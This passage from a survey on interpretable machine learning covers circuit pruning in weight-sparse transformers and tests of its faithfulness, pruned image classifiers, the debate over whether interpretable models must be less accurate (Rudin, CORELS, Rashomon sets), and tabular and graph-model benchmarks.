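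Limiting activations alone may not be enough to separate concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an earlier design, SoLU, in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones and tend to represent one concept each. The suppressed neurons still carry mixtures of concepts at low strength, and a later step that rescales the activations can amplify these mixtures again. Setting most weights to zero instead restricts which neurons can influence each other.

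### Pruning the model to a circuit

Each task is a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because that determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow the variable's name.

Gao and colleagues describe a circuit as nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes. To find a circuit, they give every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text, a procedure called mean ablation. The weights stay as they are, and a search adjusts the switches to minimise

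task loss + β × (number of nodes left on)

where β sets the price of each node. The search looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means that the correct token gets a probability of about 86%, as a geometric average. Before measuring the final loss, the researchers rescale and shift the circuit's output scores, because its probabilities are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

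### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in three steps:

1. An early MLP layer computes two numbers for each token. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. The "quote type" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening mark.
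3. The head copies the quote type from that position. A positive value makes a double mark more likely as the next token, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

For example, suppose the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and the other 19 tokens a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the opening mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19), or 89% of the attention. If the quote type is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for other tokens, the head copies +0.89 or −0.89 to the end of the string.

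This fully explains how the model does the task, but not everything the components do. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. Some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and interpreted circuits by hand only for those. Each took about a day, including the time spent removing unnecessary nodes that the automatic search had left in.

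### Circuit size and capability

For comparison, the researchers pruned dense models in the same way. At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of the dense models, averaged across tasks. Matching the loss matters because a model that has learned less might have smaller circuits for that reason alone.

Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss and interpretability by the number of edges in the circuits. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Wider models allow a better trade-off, and widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both measures. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of positions in each matrix, so the same number of non-zero weights gives each neuron about half as many connections,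 but training can place those weights in more positions. More training data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

So far the gains from scale have a limit, because Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Better methods could reduce some of this, such as the computation wasted on neurons that never activate. The rest arises because hardware processes scattered weights more slowly than dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its units for dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the units that can handle scattered weights. The researchers expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense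 ones. Steerling-8B's concept layer seems to need far less extra computation, but it leaves the network beneath it unexplained.

### What average activations show and miss

A small circuit isn't necessarily faithful, so Gao and colleagues tested each circuit in two ways. When they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, the model still performed the task well. When they instead fixed the circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the network intact, performance dropped severely. These tests resemble the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests used for input features. Together they show that the circuit can do the task and that the rest of the network can't do it adequately without the circuit.

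The two tests can give different results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, a small circuit was enough to make the prediction, but much of the probability remained after it was removed, probably because the model had other ways to predict the same word.

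Passing the necessity test is also weak evidence about how a circuit works. If every route to the answer runs through one node near the output, any circuit containing that node will pass, even if the rest of the circuit is wrong.

Mean ablation can hide a node's importance. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2 over the wrong one, and a node outside the circuit raises or lowers the lead by 3 equally often. The node's average effect is zero, so with mean ablation the circuit is always right. With the node's real values, the lead is either 5 or −1, so the node determines whether the model answers correctly.

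A stricter test, causal scrubbing, would detect this. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with a real value from other text and swaps values that are equivalent under the explanation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass. In early experiments, it was much harder to replace irrelevant nodes with real values without hurting performance than to replace them with averages (mean ablation). They argue that unnatural average values should usually hurt a circuit's performance rather than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look smaller than they are.

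They also prefer mean ablation to activation patching, which swaps activations between two matched prompts. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Fixing those activations at their average does reveal it.

### Predicting the whole model's mistakes

The best evidence for one circuit comes from a prediction about the unpruned model. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. In the proposed circuit, the model marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages those marks over all preceding tokens. A second head then produces a double bracket if the average exceeds a threshold.

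An average depends on length as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates them. After 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, and the model should treat the nested list as flat. The researchers found this failure in the full model, and it closely followed the strength of the channel that stores the average. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

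This test doesn't depend on mean ablation, and it meets the standard that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. Dense models of similar capability, which have different connections, also failed on long lists, so the mistake alone can't establish the exact circuit. The match with the channel's strength is more specific evidence.

### Circuits that pruning creates

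*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the method on two-layer transformers trained on simple children's stories. The three sparse models had between 0.5 and 1.3 million non-zero weights. Drori used three language tasks, such as completing "when leo ran to the beach" with "he". On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given loss. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller than on the other tasks.

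Drori then replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit that chose the right word more than 95% of the time, although nothing in training would have taught the model such a rule. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. Pruning can combine unrelated parts of a network into a new circuit, so some of the circuits it finds may be products of the search.

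Circuits for real tasks also differed from the full model. In the full model, one attention head focused on the name in the sentence. Pruning removed the nodes that direct this attention, so in the circuit the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names. In another circuit, a node indicated the gender of the first name in a sentence, but in the full model the same node's activation at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that name.

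The clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun equally well by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they had used the wrong rule.

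Layer normalisation causes part of the problem because it rescales activations to a standard size. If the circuit contributes 1 to an activation of size 10, its share after rescaling is 0.1. If pruning shrinks the whole activation to 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. It also improved one model's performance on same-gender sentences but worsened a smaller model's.

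These results don't transfer directly to the original circuits. Drori replaced inactive nodes with zeros rather than averages because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter on Drori's post reported that averages gave smaller circuits than zeros, but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

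Another reply described similar problems with a different method and suggested having an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to switch off and which to leave running, to maximize the loss. In the earlier example, the adversary could leave the omitted node running and expose the wrong answers. It would have to make the same choice for every input in a batch, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

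Drori faults the pruning method, not training with sparse weights. The full model's behaviour supports the bracket-counting circuit, but the 16-fold reduction in size depends on automatic pruning. The sparse and dense models were pruned the same way, so the ratio may hold under a stricter method. Drori proposes testing this next.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid these problems by leaving the model almost intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

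To test a rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applies. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L₂ the loss when the weight is on only where the rule applies. Then:

recovery = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that all of the weight's benefit comes from positions where the rule applies. Switching the weight on only where the rule does not apply gives a second figure, the inverse, which should be near zero. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it applies to no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes rules such as "always".

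Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested samples of non-zero MLP weights from two sparse and two dense models. The strictest rate in the table counts only weights whose average score on ten new texts reliably passes.

| Model | Same text used to write the rule | New text | Ten pieces of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
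| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both were trained on the same stories. Weights with larger effects were more likely to have a rule that worked. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds mainly to numbers. Each of its nine incoming weights has its own rule, and some of these rules are for one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

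Even in the best model, about 85% of the sampled weights failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the rules covered only nearby tokens and couldn't express conditions such as "inside an open string". The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the four models. A successful rule predicts when a weight matters but not what it computes, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't treat it as a full explanation. Removing one weight at a time can also miss weights that duplicate each other.

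### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models take too much compute to replace the dense models that people use, so Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and added small bridges that translate between the two models' activations before each attention step and each MLP. The training objective rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for giving the same output as the dense model.

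In one test with four-layer models, the researchers gave the dense model code with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while", but this effect was weaker.

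These tests show that the bridge can find a change in the dense model's activations that has the expected effect, but not that the dense model computes the quote type through the same circuit. Like a transcoder, a bridged model can match the output while computing it differently, and the researchers tested this one on only two tasks. They suggest using bridges for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because covering everything a large model can do would take too much compute.

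### Pruning existing image classifiers

Another way to get a sparse model, which takes less computation, is to train it normally and remove its smallest weights afterwards. Several researchers have asked whether this pruning makes post-hoc explanations more faithful. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18, an image classifier, in stages and retrained the remaining weights. Its accuracy on ten kinds of picture fell only from 84.15% with no pruning to 83.99% with 70% of the weights removed.

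They then deleted the pixels that each explanation ranked highest, filled the gaps with values estimated from nearby pixels, and measured how fast accuracy fell. For the plain gradient, this score was best with 20% of the weights removed. For Integrated Gradients, it changed little up to 20% and was best at 50% to 70%, although the maps were sparsest at about 20%, so a more concentrated map was not always more faithful. They also used another method to extract concepts from the network for a single class, parachutes. From 30% pruning onwards, these concepts became less coherent, mixing parachutes with unrelated textures. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) reported that pruning made explanations of traffic-sign classifiers both sparser and more faithful.

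A faster fall in accuracy may also mean that the pruned model is more fragile. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, checked for this by also deleting pixels in random order. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, an image transformer, and then retrained it. The table shows the results for one pruning method. The deletion score is the explanation's advantage over random order, and the last row is the share of its accuracy that the model keeps when a random 10% of its nodes are fixed at their averages.

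| Measure | Dense | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of weights into groups | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Deletion score, relative to random | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy kept after random damage | 76% | 50% | 2% |

The pruned models' confidence fell whichever pixels were removed, so without a random baseline the deletion test seemed to show that pruning improved the explanations. At 90% pruning, the explanations were barely better than random. Suwal and colleagues didn't subtract a random baseline from their scores, so this fragility could account for some of the improvement they found. Retraining alone can also change the scores. Zhang therefore retrained a dense model without pruning it, which changed most measures of neurons, features and explanations at least as much as 70% pruning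 did.

Zhang also extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes. To address two of Drori's concerns, Zhang trained the circuits to copy the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and limited how much layer normalisation could amplify what was left. Zhang then trimmed the circuits until all the models' circuits matched their models equally well. The pruned models' circuits had far fewer weights than the dense model's, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere, and they had slightly more nodes. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's, which is a reason to repeat Gao and colleagues' comparison with such a limit in place.

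To check that the circuits were real, Zhang pruned the model without retraining and then restored some of the lost weights. For each class, restoring weights in its own dense circuit reversed most of the damage, 93% in total across the classes. Restoring equally many weights in random nodes or in another class's circuit reversed at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators, for example, fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights in the alligator circuit. The circuits therefore contain much of what the model needs for each class, but each has about 11,000 nodes, far too many for anyone to read.

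These results may differ from Gao and colleagues' because of when the weights are set to zero. Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity limit can organise a model's computation around few connections, whereas pruning after training removes connections from a computation that is already organised. Nobody has tested this by training the same image model with sparse weights from the start.

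## Whether interpretable models predict less accurately

Selecting part of the input, predicting through named concepts and setting most weights to zero all restrict what a model can compute. In some experiments, each restriction has reduced accuracy or required extra computation, and many researchers expect the same of every interpretable model. Restricting a model cannot raise the best accuracy achievable on the training data, but it could raise accuracy on new data.

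### What a restriction does to accuracy

Let F₁ be a restricted class of models, such as decision trees with at most five leaves (end points), and let F₂ be a larger class that contains it, such as trees with at most 500. If L̂(f) is the training loss of a model f, then

lowest L̂(f) in F₁ ≥ lowest L̂(f) in F₂

because the best model in F₁ is also a member of F₂. The same would hold for loss on new data if someone could pick the best model in each class for those data. But a developer has to pick a model using the training sample, and a larger class offers more ways to fit that sample's accidents.

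For example, suppose a lender has records of 12 borrowers, one born in each month, and 10 of them repaid. Among all borrowers, 80% of people born in any given month repay. Models in the restricted class make the same prediction for everyone, and the best one predicts repayment, which is right for 83% of the sample. Models in the larger class make a separate prediction for each month, so the best one fits the sample perfectly. On new borrowers, the restricted model is right 80% of the time. The model from the larger class is right for 80% of people born in ten of the months but only 20% of those born in the other two, an average of 70%.

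With 100 borrowers per birth month, most people in every month would almost certainly have repaid, and the two models would make the same predictions. If repayment did depend on birth month, the larger class of models would predict more accurately once the lender had enough data. A restriction is therefore more likely to help when data are scarce or noisy, and to hurt when it excludes a real pattern.

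The inequality also applies only if one class of models contains the other. Neither logistic regressions nor decision trees contain the other class, so we can't rank their accuracy by logic alone.

### A trade-off cited without measurements

Scafarto and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg as earlier work that documented a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is an opinion piece and contains no accuracy measurements. Its closest argument is that explanations lose information about the model's reasoning, which concerns faithfulness rather than predictive accuracy.

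Their own method, INGENIOUS, provides some evidence of a trade-off, since it was slightly less accurate when its edge weights were sparser. The loss was smaller on simple datasets, where every method reached perfect accuracy.

Another common source is a chart that DARPA, the US defence research agency, published in a 2016 call for research proposals. It shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart's axes have no units and that the chart isn't based on data.

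### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and past offences. Rudin argues that when such data is carefully prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones.

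The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list's rates of true and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS.

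CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the list gets another rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least 1 percentage point. The search finds the best possible list, whereas older methods add rules one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. When an older method performs badly, the cause may be its search rather than the restriction to rules.

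Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine-learning model. But Rudin adds that standard and interpretable learning methods seem about equally accurate at predicting reoffending. One reason may be that nobody can predict it well from the available data, so a complex model has little room to improve on a simple one.

Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. An opaque model that is slightly more accurate in testing could lose that advantage in use because of such errors.

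Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models they found were sparse. In such a project, interpretability can raise accuracy, though a comparison on a fixed dataset would not show this.

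In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes. Examples like this come mostly from Rudin's own projects, so they show that interpretable models can be accurate, but not how often they are.

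Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing time and expertise to build. Madsen and colleagues consider this decisive in practice. They argue that companies often lack the staff to design custom interpretable models and would have to use basic ones such as decision trees, which are not competitive. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, which would at least force them to try those methods.

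### Many equally accurate models

Rudin explains these results by first observing that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If a dataset allows many accurate models, at least one of them is probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this idea into theorems. For a class of models F, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is close to the lowest in the class:

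Rashomon set = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}

Here f̂ is the model with the lowest training loss and θ is the extra loss that the user will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set. The "true" Rashomon set instead uses the expected loss on new data, with a tolerance γ.

The first theorem assumes that the true Rashomon set of the larger class F₂ includes at least one model from the simple class F₁. Let L* be the lowest expected loss on new data of any model in F₂. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − ε, the training loss of the best simple model lies between

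L* − √[(ln|F₁| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n]

and

L* + γ + √[ln(1/ε) / 2n]

where |F₁| is the number of simple models. With 1,000 simple models, 10,000 examples, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, both limits are about 0.025 from L*. The result is useful because a developer can search the small class and still come close to the best model in the large one. But nobody can check the assumption, because the true Rashomon set depends on data that nobody has.

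The assumption is likely to hold if the simple models are a random sample of the larger class. If 1% of 100,000 models are accurate, a random sample of 526 meets the guarantee with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are accurate, the sample must include 5,156 models. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is artificial, since simple models are never a random sample in practice.

A further theorem replaces random sampling with two conditions. The loss must change smoothly as a model's predictions change, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within a distance δ of it. Under these conditions, the number of simple, accurate models that the Rashomon set is guaranteed to contain grows with the size of the set. This result depends largely on the second condition. If a simple model always lies close to the best complex one, and a small change in predictions can cause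 only a small change in loss, then an accurate simple model exists however many other accurate models there are.

That condition becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows. In one of the approximation results that Semenova and colleagues list, a function that is constant on each of N fixed regions approximates a smooth function of d features with an error at most proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving this bound requires 2ᵈ times as many regions, or four times as many for two features and 1,024 times as many for ten.

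The Rashomon set can also be large without containing the kind of simple model a developer has in mind. Suppose a machine fails exactly when one of its two valves is open and the other is closed, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree that checks both valves can predict every failure, and adding splits on irrelevant features produces many other trees that are just as accurate. But a model that adds up a separate score for each valve can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% of cases. A developer who tried only additive models would wrongly conclude that the problem needs a black box, when a simple tree with four leaves predicts every case correctly.

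Semenova and colleagues ran experiments on 52 public datasets, 38 for classification and 14 for predicting a number. They gradually enlarged the class of models by allowing deeper trees or more complex polynomials. On all 52, the lowest training loss fell, then levelled off as the Rashomon ratio began to shrink. This turning point was often a good choice of model size. They also found that when the Rashomon set was large, most learning algorithms performed similarly and accurate sparse models existed.

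Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest running several standard algorithms first. If they all perform about equally well, a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. Similar scores do not guarantee success, though. In the valve example, random forests and neural networks could all reach 100% accuracy while every additive model failed.

### Comparisons on tabular data

How much accuracy interpretable models lose depends heavily on the dataset and on which interpretable model is used in the comparison. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque models (a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up many small trees) with logistic regression and decision trees. It also introduces XNNTab, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable. The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare classes count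 as much as common ones. The last column is the difference between the scores of the best opaque model and the better of logistic regression and the decision tree.

| Dataset | Best opaque model | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.028 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.016 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.015 |
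| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.036 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.098 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.190 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.042 |

On five of the seven datasets, the better of the two simple models scored within 0.05 of the best opaque one. The smallest differences may be noise, since standard deviations were as high as 0.032. On GE, the difference was 0.190 even though the opaque models also did poorly, so simple models do not always match complex ones on hard problems. If logistic regression had been the only simple model tested, interpretable models would have looked far less accurate, with scores more than 0.4 lower on three datasets.

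XNNTab scored within 0.01 of the ordinary neural network on every dataset, so making the features readable barely affected performance. It still scored 0.064 below XGBoost on CO. The paper classes XNNTab as fully interpretable, but that depends on whether the descriptions of its learned features are accurate, a doubt that also applies to sparse autoencoders in language models. The scores also don't account for the size of the decision trees, and a tree with hundreds of leaves can be read only one path at a time.

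Rule models show a similar pattern. *TT-Sparse* (2026) introduces a method for learning short sets of rules and tests it on 28 tabular datasets, 14 of them with two classes. The rules were competitive with TabM, a leading neural network for tables, on seven of the two-class datasets, including COMPAS and several on credit and health, and they beat it on one about heart disease. GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best possible sparse decision tree, often produced the smallest models in the comparison, but they were frequently less accurate. Extreme sparsity can therefore reduce accuracy even where a somewhat longer set of rules would not.

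Additive models allow more flexibility without mixing the features together. They have the form

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

where each f is a curve that a reader can inspect. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) learn these curves from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites a benchmark from the documentation of the software that provides EBMs, in which they were competitive with XGBoost and random forests. Documentation for a product is weak evidence on its own, but a review of other research points the same way. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

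Billa and colleagues ran their own, much larger comparison, though only among interpretable models. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets where the task is to predict a number, and seven methods on 79 datasets with two classes. For predicting numbers, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently the best. For classification, no method was reliably the best, and the properties of a dataset did little to predict which method would be most accurate. A developer who tries only one interpretable classifier could therefore easily overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Trying several takes time, and Billa and colleagues found that models designed to be sparse took significantly longer to train.

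*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, and that additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets. An interpretable model that beats a neural network on tabular data may therefore still be less accurate than boosted trees. Each boosted tree is readable, but the prediction is a sum over many trees, which makes the whole model harder to interpret. Individual decisions may still have short explanations, as Sun and colleagues found with their Sparse Explanation Value.

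### Images and text

Unlike most columns in a table, a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images and that a short list of pixels would not be a sensible explanation. A simple model also has little chance of working directly on thousands of pixels, because the patterns that matter can appear anywhere in the picture. The model has to learn useful features first, usually with a neural network.

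Rudin proposes making the last part of a neural network interpretable. A prototype network stores parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble them, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a class. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. However, an opaque network still computes the similarities, so a reader can see that two patches count as similar but not why. Madsen and colleagues list prototype networks among the designs that constrain only part of the model.

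Madsen and colleagues consider decision trees uncompetitive with pretrained language models on text, so the realistic choice is again between an opaque network and a partly readable one. Good accuracy in a partly readable network supports Rudin's position less than good accuracy in a three-rule list, because much of the network's computation stays hidden.

### Accuracy and faithfulness in graph networks

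Accuracy may also affect how faithfully post-hoc methods can explain an opaque model. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, treat each explanation as a surrogate p for the network F. They make random changes to a graph G to get altered copies G′, and calculate

unfaithfulness = average of [(p(G) − p(G′)) − (F(G) − F(G′))]²

The approximation gap measures how much the surrogate's response to changes differs from the network's, so lower is better. On Cora, a graph of scientific papers, one method's explanation scored 0.09 when it kept every edge and weighted each by importance. Dropping the low-weight edges to make the explanation sparser raised the score to 3.81, because edges that seemed unimportant had still affected how the network responded to changes.

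Wang and colleagues then trained networks on Cora and on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph that contains small house-shaped patterns, and explained copies saved at different stages of training. On both, every explanation method became less faithful as the network became more accurate. They suggest that a network is closer to linear early in training, and so easier to approximate.

The result covers two datasets and small networks with two or three graph layers. The measure may also exaggerate the trend, because it depends on the scale of the network's outputs, which often grows during training. If a network's response to a change grows from 1 to 3, the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.36 even if the surrogate captures 80% of the response both times. Another measure showed the opposite trend on BA-Shapes, where several methods became better at picking out the edges of the house-shaped patterns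 as the network's accuracy improved.
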